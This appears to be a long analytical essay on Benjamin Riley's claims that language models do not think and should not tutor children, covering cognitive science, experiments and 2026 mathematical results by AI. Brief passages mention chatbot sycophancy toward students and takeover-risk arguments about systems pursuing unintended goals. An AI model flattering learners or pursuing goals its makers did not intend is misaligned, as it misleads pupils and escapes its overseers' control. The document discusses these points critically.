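# Benjamin Riley's critique of AI thinking and of AI in schools

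## Who Benjamin Riley is and what he claims

Benjamin Riley is an American writer on education and artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the systems behind chatbots do not think as people do, and that schools should not use them to tutor children. According to *Benjamin Riley*, a July 2024 interview on the education news site The 74, he spent five years as policy director of the NewSchools Venture Fund, which finances new models of schooling. In 2015 he founded Deans for Impact, a nonprofit that enlisted the deans of university education schools to bring cognitive science findings into teacher training. He now runs Cognitive Resonance, a consultancy and newsletter that he calls a "think and do" tank.

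Riley started the newsletter in 2024, prompted by ChatGPT. In September 2026 he wrote in *SPECIAL REPORT* (2026) that he had been publishing essays there for just over two years. On the newsletter's description page, Cognitive Resonance says that he spent a year talking to AI researchers, trying to form a "mental model" of these systems that most reasonably educated adults could follow. He particularly credits Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human cognition for four decades. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), he called her articles and books "invaluable". Riley's work is mostly explaining other people's research to general readers, so his case depends a good deal on whether he has picked the right science and read it correctly.

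### How a language model produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, written P(next token | all earlier tokens).

Developers set the weights by running the network over an enormous amount of existing text. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To predict well across novels,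 chemistry papers and computer code, the network has to learn many regularities that nobody writes in by hand.

An LLM produces text one token at a time. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris". The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole network again on the longer text, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. No step in this basic loop checks a sentence against the world, and the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. That is one way to understand the claim that LLMs are "always hallucinating", which comes up in Cognitive Resonance's *How to outwit generative AI*, Riley's May 2025 conversation with Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. The claim is fair as a description of the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often LLMs produce false sentences, which training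 can change a lot.

A network that has only been through this first stage is awkward to use. It may follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights towards the preferred kind. For mathematics and programming, they can also let the model make many attempts at a problem, check the results automatically, and strengthen whatever led to the attempts that passed. Models trained in this way often write out long intermediate working before they answer. That working becomes part of the text, so every later token can depend on it.

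Many products also connect the model to other software. Khan Academy pointed The 74 to a blog post explaining that its tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, now used a calculator for numerical problems instead of relying on the model's predictions.

Riley says that an LLM only makes "statistical guesses" about what text to produce. The phrase fits well after the first stage of training, because the model's probabilities then estimate what a human writer would have put next. Later stages shift those probabilities towards text that people rated highly or that passed a test, so the phrase fits less well. The model still produces one token at a time, but we can't infer from this what kind of calculation the network does before each one.

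### What he takes from cognitive science

Cognitive science is the study of how minds take in, store and use information. It draws on psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. It developed in the mid-twentieth century, partly in reaction to behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour through stimulus and reward without reference to mental processes. Riley uses a small part of the field, mostly what teachers can apply in the classroom.

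Attention selects what a person processes from everything going on. Working memory holds what the person is thinking about at that moment, but only a handful of items for a few seconds. Long-term memory is durable and has no known practical limit. The three work together when, for example, a pupil solves 3x + 5 = 20. If she knows from memory that 15 divided by 3 is 5, she has room to think about why she should subtract 5 from both sides. A classmate who has to count out the division on his fingers may lose track of the algebra. Riley cares so much about building knowledge in long-term memory because it reduces the load on working memory. When schools fail to build it, he told The 74, thinking gets "harder and harder", and some pupils stop trying.

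Riley takes another idea from Daniel Willingham, a cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia, who often says that our minds "are not built to think". Willingham means that effortful thinking is tiring, like exercise, and that people avoid it when they can. Riley complains that the makers of education technology "assume away that problem". He expects a device that takes over the hard parts of schoolwork, above all writing, to appeal most to the pupils who find school hardest, while children who already enjoy learning mostly leave it alone, which would widen the existing gap between them. Experiments can test this prediction about behaviour.

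The last idea Riley borrows is cultural learning, which means learning from other people by imitation, teaching and shared practice. He sees schools as institutions for passing on knowledge in this way. On the education podcast The ERRR Podcast, he recommended books including Cecilia Heyes's *Cognitive Gadgets* and Merlin Donald's *Origins of the Modern Mind*, both of which argue that culture plays a large part in shaping human thought.

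None of these ideas is about machines. If pupils learn by effort, and a chatbot spares them the effort, they will learn less whether or not the chatbot thinks. Riley tends to present his views on learning and on LLMs as one argument, but a reader could accept either without the other.

### The claim in the 2024 letter

Riley's clearest early statement is *AI is not doomed to fail in education* (2024), an open letter of 31 July to Robin Lake, who directs the Center for Reinventing Public Education and had written a reply to an interview he gave. Riley objected to the interview's headline, which described AI as "destined to fail" in education, because he had never said so and wouldn't. He wrote that AI is a tool, like a hammer, which can hit a nail or a head.

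Riley claimed that an LLM is only a tool of "cognitive automation", which produces the output of mental work without the thinking a person would do to get there. He said that an LLM does not think, reason, or have a sense of the world the way humans do. He also said that it cannot generalize, form abstractions, or develop a theory of mind (a working idea of what is going on in the head of the person typing) the way humans do.

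That repeated ending makes the claim much weaker than "AI cannot think". A machine that did any thinking at all would disprove "AI cannot think", but it might still not think the way humans do, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. So no feat of an LLM, however difficult, can refute the letter's list on its own. Someone would also have to show how the LLM did it and that its method resembled ours.

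Riley's cautious wording makes his claim easier to defend, but the weaker claim also supports less. A difference in process is not necessarily a defect, especially in a tool. To draw a conclusion about tutoring from his list, Riley must also assume that a tutor has to do these things the way humans do, or at least that a machine doing them differently will do them badly. In the letter he mostly treats this as obvious. He calls the LLM a "stochastic parrot", a term the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues use for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning, and then exclaims that parrots should not be teaching kids.

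Riley's premises describe what LLMs can do "right now", but he concludes that they should not tutor children "at present, and probably not ever". Premises about the present can't support "probably not ever", but an older argument that he repeats in the same letter might. Ten years earlier he had opposed personalized learning, in which software adapts the content and pace of study to each pupil, because he thought it ran against how people learn. If he was right, better software would not fix that problem.

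Riley does not always keep to the careful version of his claim. Earlier that July he told The 74 that "there is no thinking happening on the part of an LLM", and he agreed with the interviewer that an exchange with one is an illusion of conversation. This claim is stronger because it leaves out the comparison with human thinking. Critics who attack him for saying that AI cannot think therefore have a basis for attributing that view to him, though the letter, where he set out to be specific, is the better guide to what he can defend.

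### Between the enthusiasts and those who fear extinction

Riley gave his position on AI risk in Cognitive Resonance's founding newsletter post, *Building Human Knowledge to Halt AI Hype*, and the description page repeats it. He offers a "pragmatic perspective" between people who promise that generative AI will improve every aspect of life and those who suggest that AI will become fully sentient, turn on us and cause human extinction. He sees generative AI as simply a tool, impressive in some respects and concerning in others, and far less mysterious than it first appears.

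This makes his position clear, but it isn't much of an argument against the fear of extinction. Most serious versions of that fear concern very capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, which a system could do without being sentient. Calling AI a tool answers the worry only if AI stays a tool. Riley gave a fuller reply later, in an essay for The Verge arguing that larger language models will not turn into superintelligence.

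His place in the middle also applies only to that scale, and he was never moderate about social harm. In the subtitle of the 2024 letter, he warned that society "may change irreparably for the worse", and in the text he grouped AI with cars, guns and social media as technologies that people wrongly treat as inevitable.

Riley also dislikes it when others sort AI sceptics into two camps. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided them into those who consider AI real and dangerous and those who consider it fake and bad. Riley replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) that nearly everything about this was wrong, and he proposed a longer list of groups. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted at least nine. Riley had placed Willison among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who want to understand what the systems can do and enjoy finding where they break, and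 Willison thought that sounded right.

### From "middle ground" to "smash"

In 2024 Riley mostly asked for caution. That spring, he argued in *Generative AI in Education*, an essay for the journal Education Next, that schools should understand how minds work before deciding whether and how to use generative AI. He told The 74 that LLMs were "incredible" and could be very useful for certain purposes. He also said he was no Luddite who wanted to "burn this all down" and was trying to stand on a "middle ground".

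Riley's 2025 titles on Cognitive Resonance differ in tone from his earlier ones. In April he published "Battle lines being drawn", which he described as a roll call of people in US education "aligning with technofascism". "Something rotten in AI research" followed in May. On 1 July he published "Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI", insisting in the subtitle that focusing on the failures of LLMs is not cherry picking. He has a point, since a failure can reveal more about how something works than another success. But a collection of failures doesn't give an error rate, which a school needs when deciding whether to buy a tutoring program. Riley had acknowledged this gap a year earlier, when he said "we just don't know" how often Khanmigo makes mistakes with seventh-graders.

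By 2026 Riley was writing for people who already wanted to resist AI in schools. Cognitive Resonance's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education* lists ten steps to try on an "AI-in-education enthusiast". The first is to ask them to clarify their premise, and the last is to appeal to poetry, which he tells readers not to expect much from. That September he began reporting on Alpha School, a private school network that promotes AI-driven schooling. On 23 October he wrote in *The future of education isn’t here* (2026) that "we must smash this effort".

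The effort he meant is what he calls the Silicon Valley project to replace human teachers with AI and technology, and he wants "humane schooling" in its place. He was not calling for an end to LLMs. Still, the verb is one a Luddite would use, and two years earlier he had taken care to say he wasn't one. His tone had become angrier, and his subject had changed too. The early essays are largely about what a tool can and cannot do, while much of the 2026 writing is about the people selling it. In November he introduced an interview with the media scholar David Karpf, *Back to the Futurity* (2026), as a conversation about "why Silicon Valley is so terrible".

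The change is smaller than it may seem. Riley's founding post already had "halt AI hype" in its title and promised the occasional snarky piece. In July 2024 he called his conclusion against LLM tutors "unwavering". In the letter to Lake he pointed out that schools can limit AI just as they can ban smartphones. The 2026 guide also appeals to policy and norms to argue that none of this is inevitable.

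His view of how people prefer to learn has not changed either. In *Seeing like a school* (December 2026), Riley describes a fine spring day at a brewery in Austin, with every outdoor table packed and almost nobody inside. He compares learning from technology to sitting indoors. He grants that it works, since everyone has fixed something with the help of a YouTube video, but suggests that people will always prefer to learn from another person. He ties this to the theory of cultural evolution, though the brewery is weak evidence for "always", and pupils may not learn most from what they prefer. Because his claim is about people, it could be true even if LLMs turned out to think.

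## The argument that language models do not think

Riley made his fullest case about machine thinking in "Large language mistake", an essay that the technology news site The Verge ran in November 2025. He was answering the heads of AI companies, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had announced that superintelligence was close. By superintelligence they mean AI that far outdoes people at almost all mental work. His argument has four steps:

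1. LLMs are models of language. They pick up correlations between tokens in a huge amount of text and use them to predict what should come next.
2. In humans, thought is largely independent of language.
3. So better models of language give us little reason to expect an intelligence that matches or surpasses our own.
4. Scientists replace their concepts when they become dissatisfied with them. An AI system has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with its data, so it can't make that kind of leap.

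The last step doesn't depend on the others. Riley presents it as a final hurdle for any AI system that somehow learns to do everything people can do now.

Futurism's headline, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, and Slashdot's, *'AI Can't Think'*, made the claim sound absolute. Riley's own wording, "little reason to believe", is a judgement about the evidence, although the end of his essay goes nearly as far as the headlines when it calls AI "forever trapped" in the vocabulary of its data. A federal district court cited the essay within days, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a detailed rebuttal on Substack. Riley was also delighted by praise from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik.

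### The evidence from aphasia and brain scans

Riley takes his neuroscience from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), a review in *Nature* by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. If thinking needed language, people who lose language should also lose the ability to think. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly produce or follow a sentence, yet they can do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out cause and effect, and understand why other people act as they do.

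In an earlier study of this kind, *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with large lesions on the left side of the brain. All three had severe trouble with grammar but could still solve sums with brackets, where you have to see which part to do first, much as you do in a sentence with a clause inside it.

Brain scans support the same conclusion. Functional magnetic resonance imaging uses changes in blood oxygen to infer which brain regions are active. Researchers first locate a person's language network, the regions that respond when the person understands or produces language, and then give that person other tasks. The language network hardly responds during arithmetic or logic. Those tasks engage the "multiple demand network", which responds to difficult problems of many kinds.

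Scans alone wouldn't settle whether reasoning depends on language, since a brain region could respond weakly during a task and still be necessary for it. The aphasia cases address this problem, because those patients can still reason after losing language. Neither kind of evidence shows how adults learned to reason well. Most people with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, and the lessons, books and conversations of those years may have built the abilities that survived. Riley correctly points out that babies experiment on the world before they can talk, but that doesn't show that people can learn more advanced reasoning, such as long division, without language.

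Fedorenko and her co-authors call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge, and Riley agrees that it improves our thinking. The evidence for his second step is strong on what an adult brain needs in order to think at a given moment, but weaker on what minds can learn from language.

### Whether text carries thought

Riley needs that second kind of claim, because an LLM learns from language. Fedorenko and her colleagues studied where different kinds of processing happen in the brain, while Riley's conclusion is about what a network can learn from text. *The Larger Language Mistake* argues that their findings do not imply his conclusion. It emphasizes the word "reflects" in the Nature review's conclusion that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought, since a reflection has to correlate with what it reflects.

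Suppose the training text contains the line "7x = 91, so x =". A network could memorize the answer to that equation, but to give high probability to the right number in equations it has never seen, it needs some procedure that produces the same answers as division. Which part of the brain people use for arithmetic doesn't affect whether the network can learn such a procedure.

Kenneth Li and colleagues found a small case of this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. An Othello board is much simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that training on sequences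 of symbols can produce a model of what the symbols describe.

When Riley republished the essay on his newsletter, he called the people who make this objection "wing flappers". He responded by pointing to tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and Riley added playing an instrument and solving a jigsaw puzzle. He concluded that writing is an "expansive yet ultimately limited database of knowledge".

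*The Larger Language Mistake* accepts the observation but replies that a reader can infer a good deal about cycling from a detailed enough description. That's true, but someone who has read every book on cycling will still fall off. Riley is right that text leaves things out, though how much this matters depends on the job. Polanyi, who was a chemist before he was a philosopher, thought that a lot of scientific skill was tacit too. The gaps in text should therefore limit AI more in a laboratory than in mathematics, where most of the work is written down.

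Another of Riley's arguments is weaker. He writes that people can still think without speech, but that nothing is left of an LLM without language. According to the rebuttal, nothing is left of a brain's thinking without neural activity either. Removing what a system is made of doesn't show what it did while it was running.

By the end of the newsletter version, Riley had retreated to the narrower claim that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to deliver omniscient robots, which he called his "stake in the ground". This claim is about one way of building AI, and a reader who thinks that LLMs reason quite well could agree with it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, accepts that language is for communication and that this limits LLMs, but he denies that the limit applies to neural networks in general. He also finds the argument ironic, because if thought isn't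 language, that counts against the old theory that human thinking is a kind of symbol manipulation, which he says most critics of LLMs believe.

### How well "model of language" fits the models of 2026

In *A Rebuttal of Two Common Deflationary Stances Against LLM Cognition* (2025), Zak Hussain, Rui Mata and Dirk Wulff argue that people who dismiss LLMs as "just next-token prediction" rarely specify which capacity the models lack, or show that they lack it. Rewarding a network for prediction doesn't determine how it predicts, just as natural selection favored leaving descendants and produced brains that can do algebra. This objection applies less to Riley than to most, since he had named particular capacities in his 2024 letter. But his essay relies on the "next-token prediction" label, which doesn't establish much on its own.

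The argument also fits current models less well than it fitted those of 2023. Developers now train on images as well as text, teach the models to use other software, and reward them for answers that pass an automatic check. The last change probably matters most, because the model learns from answers that succeed, and these may be ones no human has written. But the output is still a string of tokens, and training still begins with an enormous amount of human writing. Riley's first step is therefore about half true of these systems, and his claim about more text mostly doesn't apply to them, because nobody at the leading companies is relying on more text alone.

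In his March 2026 conversation with Melanie Mitchell, Riley said that developers had "grafted" new capabilities into LLMs, and he asked whether these models were now the best route to something like human intelligence. Mitchell thought that dealing with novelty requires analogy and one or more "world models", or internal pictures of how things work. She didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. She was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she said having one makes learning more efficient.

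Her doubt is about what the models can do, so experiments can test it. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) goes further in *Language and Thought*, treating the whole development of AI as an experiment, one of the most expensive in history. He thinks we can learn from it how useful language is for thinking.

### A cipher as a test

Riley cites one experiment that tests this argument well. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, sentences in a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding a sentence doesn't require understanding it, so a person applying the rule letter by letter would do about as well on nonsense as on ordinary sentences. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

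A gap that large suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing at a sentence that sounded right. This is good evidence for Riley's view that language models rely on statistics where a person would follow the procedure. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 had no grasp of the rule, though, because guessing alone would not get 13% of long, improbable sentences exactly right.

The following year McCoy and his colleagues repeated the test on o1, an OpenAI model that wrote out long working before it answered. It did much better, but it was still better at producing likely answers than unlikely ones. A model that can run its own code now has little trouble with this cipher, since a line or two of code decodes any sentence, however odd.

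By the autumn of 2026, people were using AI to solve historical ciphers whose rules nobody knew. The models can't have remembered the solutions, because none existed yet. They had to help find a rule and test it against the text. Still, this doesn't prove that the bias towards likely sentences has gone. Codebreakers have always relied on knowing which letters and words are likely, so the same bias that worked against GPT-4 in 2023 helps when the message is real.

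### Kuhn, dissatisfaction and the mathematics of 2026

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually solve puzzles inside a shared framework, or paradigm. Results that don't fit accumulate until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and another replaces it. Riley adds the philosopher Richard Rorty's idea that dissatisfied scientists and artists invent new metaphors, and that the useful ones become common sense. Riley concludes that an AI system can remix what we know but will remain "a dead-metaphor machine".

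*The Larger Language Mistake* replies that nobody has shown that creativity is more than recombining old knowledge and drawing inferences from it. Einstein, Riley's example of a leap, built on the work of Mach, Maxwell and Lorentz. Its better argument is that dissatisfaction comes from noticing that something has failed. Dissatisfaction helps science because it makes a scientist drop a method that isn't working and look for another. A program that tries things, checks them and drops the failures gets much of the same benefit without feeling anything. It is harder to say whether such a program would ever drop a whole framework.

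Mathematical results from 2026 help answer part of this question. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. It implies that for a family of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as solving problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

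Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him that night. She complained that the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information redundantly so that a small test can catch errors. This one was neither of the codes she had expected, and she called it "alien craziness".

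This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine can only remix and recycle. People were making progress in the same area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, but they hadn't found this construction.

A smaller result from that spring bears more directly on Kuhn. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature (2026) reported that the strategy surprised specialists. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Jared Lichtman then shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers", Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), adding that its long-term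 significance was still unclear. An LLM produced a new idea and people took it up, which is at least how a change of concepts begins.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. In its simplest form, it states that the number of primes up to n is within about √n of what you would expect if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day.

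The Riemann proof is a less clear test of Riley's claim. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. He thinks current AI could not have done it alone. That objection doesn't apply to the October release. Most of those results came from a single prompt, according to press coverage collected by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres also reports a number theorist's remark that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which sounds more like a vast recombination than a new vocabulary.

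Silvia De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, give a different reason not to be impressed. They argue that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, in a form that other mathematicians could follow and check. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, and we now know that the hypothesis is true but can't really say why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

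That is a serious complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't show that the machine found nothing new, only that people don't understand the discovery yet. It does help Riley in one respect, because Kuhn's revolutions happen in communities, and a construction nobody understands has not changed how anyone thinks. The lack of understanding may be temporary. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to spend years reconstructing the ideas, and the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicts that readable accounts will come in time.

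Riley could argue more strongly from Kuhn's distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions. Riemann's question was 167 years old, and human researchers also posed the Unique Games Conjecture. Answering a well-defined question, even a very hard one, is puzzle-solving, which Kuhn considered normal science. Nobody has yet seen an AI system decide that a field was asking the wrong questions and persuade its researchers to ask others. These results refute Riley's claim that AI can only remix, but they leave open whether it could start a scientific revolution.

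Riley does not seem to have responded publicly to any of these results by early December 2026. He had discussed creativity and the limits of AI with Baránek that June, in *We Need the Friction of Existence* (Baránek, 2026). But *Selling a story that's lost the plot* (Riley, 2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's release, is about direct instruction in classrooms.

### Whether the danger depends on thinking

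If Riley is right that LLMs won't lead to superintelligence, then the dangers of superintelligence are remote too, at least from LLMs. But this conclusion depends on his prediction about what the systems will be able to do, and doesn't follow from the claim that they don't think as we do. Riley comes close to admitting this when he discusses chess, where machines surpassed people by quite different means. He raises the possibility that AI could become superintelligent in its own way and answers "Maybe!", but adds that he sees no obvious reason to expect this from training on text.

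People who fear advanced AI mostly argue from capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that such systems could kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", and he thinks that includes building better AI. This argument doesn't require a machine to reason as a person does, but it assumes that success in mathematics, where a computer can check every line, carries over to work where checking is slow or a matter of opinion. Marcus's doubts about the Riemann proof are relevant to that assumption, and tacit knowledge might be too.

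A system can pursue a goal without wanting it. A chess program pursues checkmate this way, and developers now reward models for reaching goals in the real world. A person with ambitions can also use a system to pursue them. These points count against another reply Riley could make, that a system that is never dissatisfied with its data might also have no ambitions, and so no reason to seize control of anything.

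In the March conversation, Mitchell complained that well-known people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians make policy on that basis. Riley told her that cognitive scientists don't take Yudkowsky seriously. Cognitive scientists are the right people to ask whether a machine has a mind, but security engineers would know better whether it can break into a power station. Mitchell's own worry was an older one, from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who feared in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust these systems too much and hand over control to them. That could go badly wrong even if the systems don't think.

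## The argument against AI tutors for children

In *Don't Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns* (Langreo, 2024), Riley named tutoring as his biggest worry about AI in education. He said AI tools are "absolutely not going to be effective at that" and might do harm. He has three reasons. First, a tutor has to tell true from false and see what a pupil has misunderstood, and he says LLMs can do neither. Second, pupils learn through mental effort, which a chatbot can take away. Third, people evolved to learn from one another. Only the first reason depends much on how good the models are.

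### Truth and misunderstanding

In the 2024 letter, Riley took it as obvious that a tutor has to think the way humans do. But a textbook doesn't think, and schools have used textbooks for centuries. He could reply that people did the thinking beforehand, because an author wrote the book, an editor checked it, and teachers using the same pages have complained about the mistakes. An LLM writes a new page for every pupil, and usually nobody checks it first. A tutor also has to respond to each pupil's particular mistakes, which a textbook doesn't have to do.

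Riley has to assume that anything answering a child's questions unsupervised must be right nearly all the time and must respond to the child's mistakes. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a requirement about the answers, which a school can check without deciding whether the machine thinks.

Software met part of the requirement long before LLMs. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built programs that identified the faulty rule behind a pupil's wrong answers in subtraction. A child who writes 52 − 17 = 45, for example, is probably taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A program can find this misconception by trying known faulty rules until one reproduces the child's answers, though it has no theory of mind and can't detect whether the child is tired or copying from a neighbour.

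The main example in Riley's Education Next essay is an algebra problem he tried with Khanmigo. A pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If P is the price of the pen, then P + (P − 2) = 2.50, so 2P = 4.50 and the pen costs $2.25. Riley simplified the equation correctly, but Khanmigo kept hinting that he had made a mistake. It even asked him to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, according to The 74. He called this "anti-learning" because the chatbot was correcting errors the pupil hadn't made.

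Riley attributes the error to the chatbot's lack of a theory of mind, but a chatbot without one could still have told him he was right if it had got the sum right. Its mistake was in arithmetic, one of the skills that have improved most since. Schools don't always buy the best models, so a cheap tutoring product may still make mistakes that the leading models don't.

A better test would be a pupil who answers that the pen costs $2 and the crayon 50 cents. The total is right, but the difference is only $1.50. A good teacher guesses at once that the pupil subtracted $2 from $2.50 and stopped. An LLM can learn about this mistake from the many texts that discuss it, but it would probably have more trouble with a confusion peculiar to one child. The Learning Agency's *Where LLMs Fail* lists feedback that misses misconceptions a human instructor would recognize. It also lists sycophancy, a chatbot's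 tendency to agree with its user, as a problem when students test their understanding.

In 2024, Riley made a related complaint in response to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had praised LLMs as infinitely patient teachers. Riley said that pupils need an "impatient teacher" who pushes their thinking. His point about misunderstanding has held up better than his point about truth, which is much weaker now.

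### What the guide tells teachers

A week after his letter to Lake, Riley published *Education Hazards of Generative AI* (Riley and Bruno, 2024), a free guide for schools that explains how LLMs work and where using them might go wrong. His co-author, Paul Bruno, is an education policy scholar at the University of Illinois, and Willingham commented on a draft. According to Cognitive Resonance's *Resources* page, people have downloaded the guide more than 25,000 times.

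*Is AI in schools promising or overhyped?* (Toppo, 2024) reported that the guide is organized around four questions. The guide says that LLMs do not learn the way humans do and that AI does not make the content schools teach obsolete. Its answer to whether LLMs can reason is "Not like humans," and its answer to whether they will become smarter than humans is "No one knows."

The first answer still holds, since no child learns to talk by reading trillions of words. The second is hard to refute, for the same reason as the list in the 2024 letter, but a teacher who took it to mean that LLMs reason badly would now be wrong about mathematics and programming. The third is about people and still holds. A pupil who knows nothing about a subject can't judge what a chatbot tells her about it, and her working memory is still small. The last answer was sensible in 2024 and more modest than Riley's essay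 in The Verge a year later, but the models already outperform nearly everyone in parts of mathematics.

Riley and Bruno warn that LLMs learn from training data and "do not learn from their interactions with students", so they may not adapt to a pupil's needs. This is only partly right today. A conversation doesn't normally change the model's weights, but the model can adjust to what the pupil has typed so far, and some products also keep notes between sessions. Studies would need to measure whether it adjusts well.

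They warn that an LLM used to plan lessons may not put them in an order that builds knowledge. They also warn that its developers probably trained it on a lot of poor teaching material from the web, and that it is more likely to produce something plausible but false as the topic gets more complex. As a remedy, they suggest giving the model examples of good material to imitate.

The warning about falsehoods has weakened the most, because the models contain far more knowledge than they did. The warning about the order in which material is taught has held up better, since a good order depends on what a particular class already knows. Aniefuna described a mismatch of this sort in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* in November 2026. Researchers were studying how teachers use chatbots to personalize lessons, and one chatbot recommended Minecraft, a game made of square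 blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter. Minecraft is popular with pupils, but it didn't fit the lesson. A geometry teacher would notice this immediately, but a pupil working alone might not.

### Learning through effort

Suppose a class of thirteen-year-olds has read about the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that ruined farms on the American plains in the 1930s, and the teacher asks for a paragraph on why it happened. One pupil starts by writing that there was a drought. Then she remembers that the plains had had droughts before, and wonders why the soil blew away this time. She recalls that farmers had ploughed up the prairie grass, and works out that the roots must have been holding the soil in place. Her paragraph is clumsy, but she had to connect the ploughing with the drought. She will probably remember that connection next month, which is what Willingham means by "memory is the residue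 of thought".

Her classmate pastes the question into a chatbot and gets a better paragraph in five seconds. Even if he reads it, he won't have noticed the puzzle about the earlier droughts, so he won't have had to solve it.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) distinguishes faults in the models' output from harms to learners, such as over-reliance. Fixing the faults could make the harms worse, because pupils who never catch a chatbot in a mistake may stop checking its answers.

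A third pupil might use a chatbot designed not to write the paragraph. It prompts her to consider whether the plains had had droughts before. She still has to do the thinking, and she may get further than she would alone. Riley's second ground for opposing AI tutors applies to software that gives answers, but he tends to treat tutoring as the same thing.

More effort doesn't always lead to more learning. John Sweller, the psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, found in the 1980s that beginners in algebra often learned more by studying worked solutions than by struggling with the same problems. Struggling can use up the working memory they need to learn the method. The right amount of help may vary with age, subject, prior knowledge and motivation, as Bellwether's *Productive Struggle* points out, and teachers adjust it as they go.

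But when an AI tutor withholds an answer, pupils can get it from a chatbot in another browser tab. If Willingham is right that people avoid effortful thinking, many pupils will do that. The 2026 guide from Cognitive Resonance cites research on "cognitive surrender", in which a person "adopts the AI’s judgment as their own". The researchers distinguish this from handing over a single task, such as arithmetic to a calculator.

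According to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), researchers at the Brookings Institution fear that pupils who hand their thinking to AI will hand over more and more of it, leading to a decline more often associated with ageing brains. That comparison goes beyond the evidence. When Microsoft (2025), which sells AI to schools, reviewed the research, it found few school studies and no long-term data on learning.

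### Minds that evolved to learn from people

Riley's third ground comes largely from Merlin Donald, a Canadian cognitive scientist. Riley (2026), in *The magic in being human*, summarizes Donald's theory that human culture developed in three phases:

- In the mimetic phase, from roughly 800,000 years ago, people learned to act things out for one another on purpose. One person could show another how to strike a stone to make a tool, and groups could share rituals such as dance.
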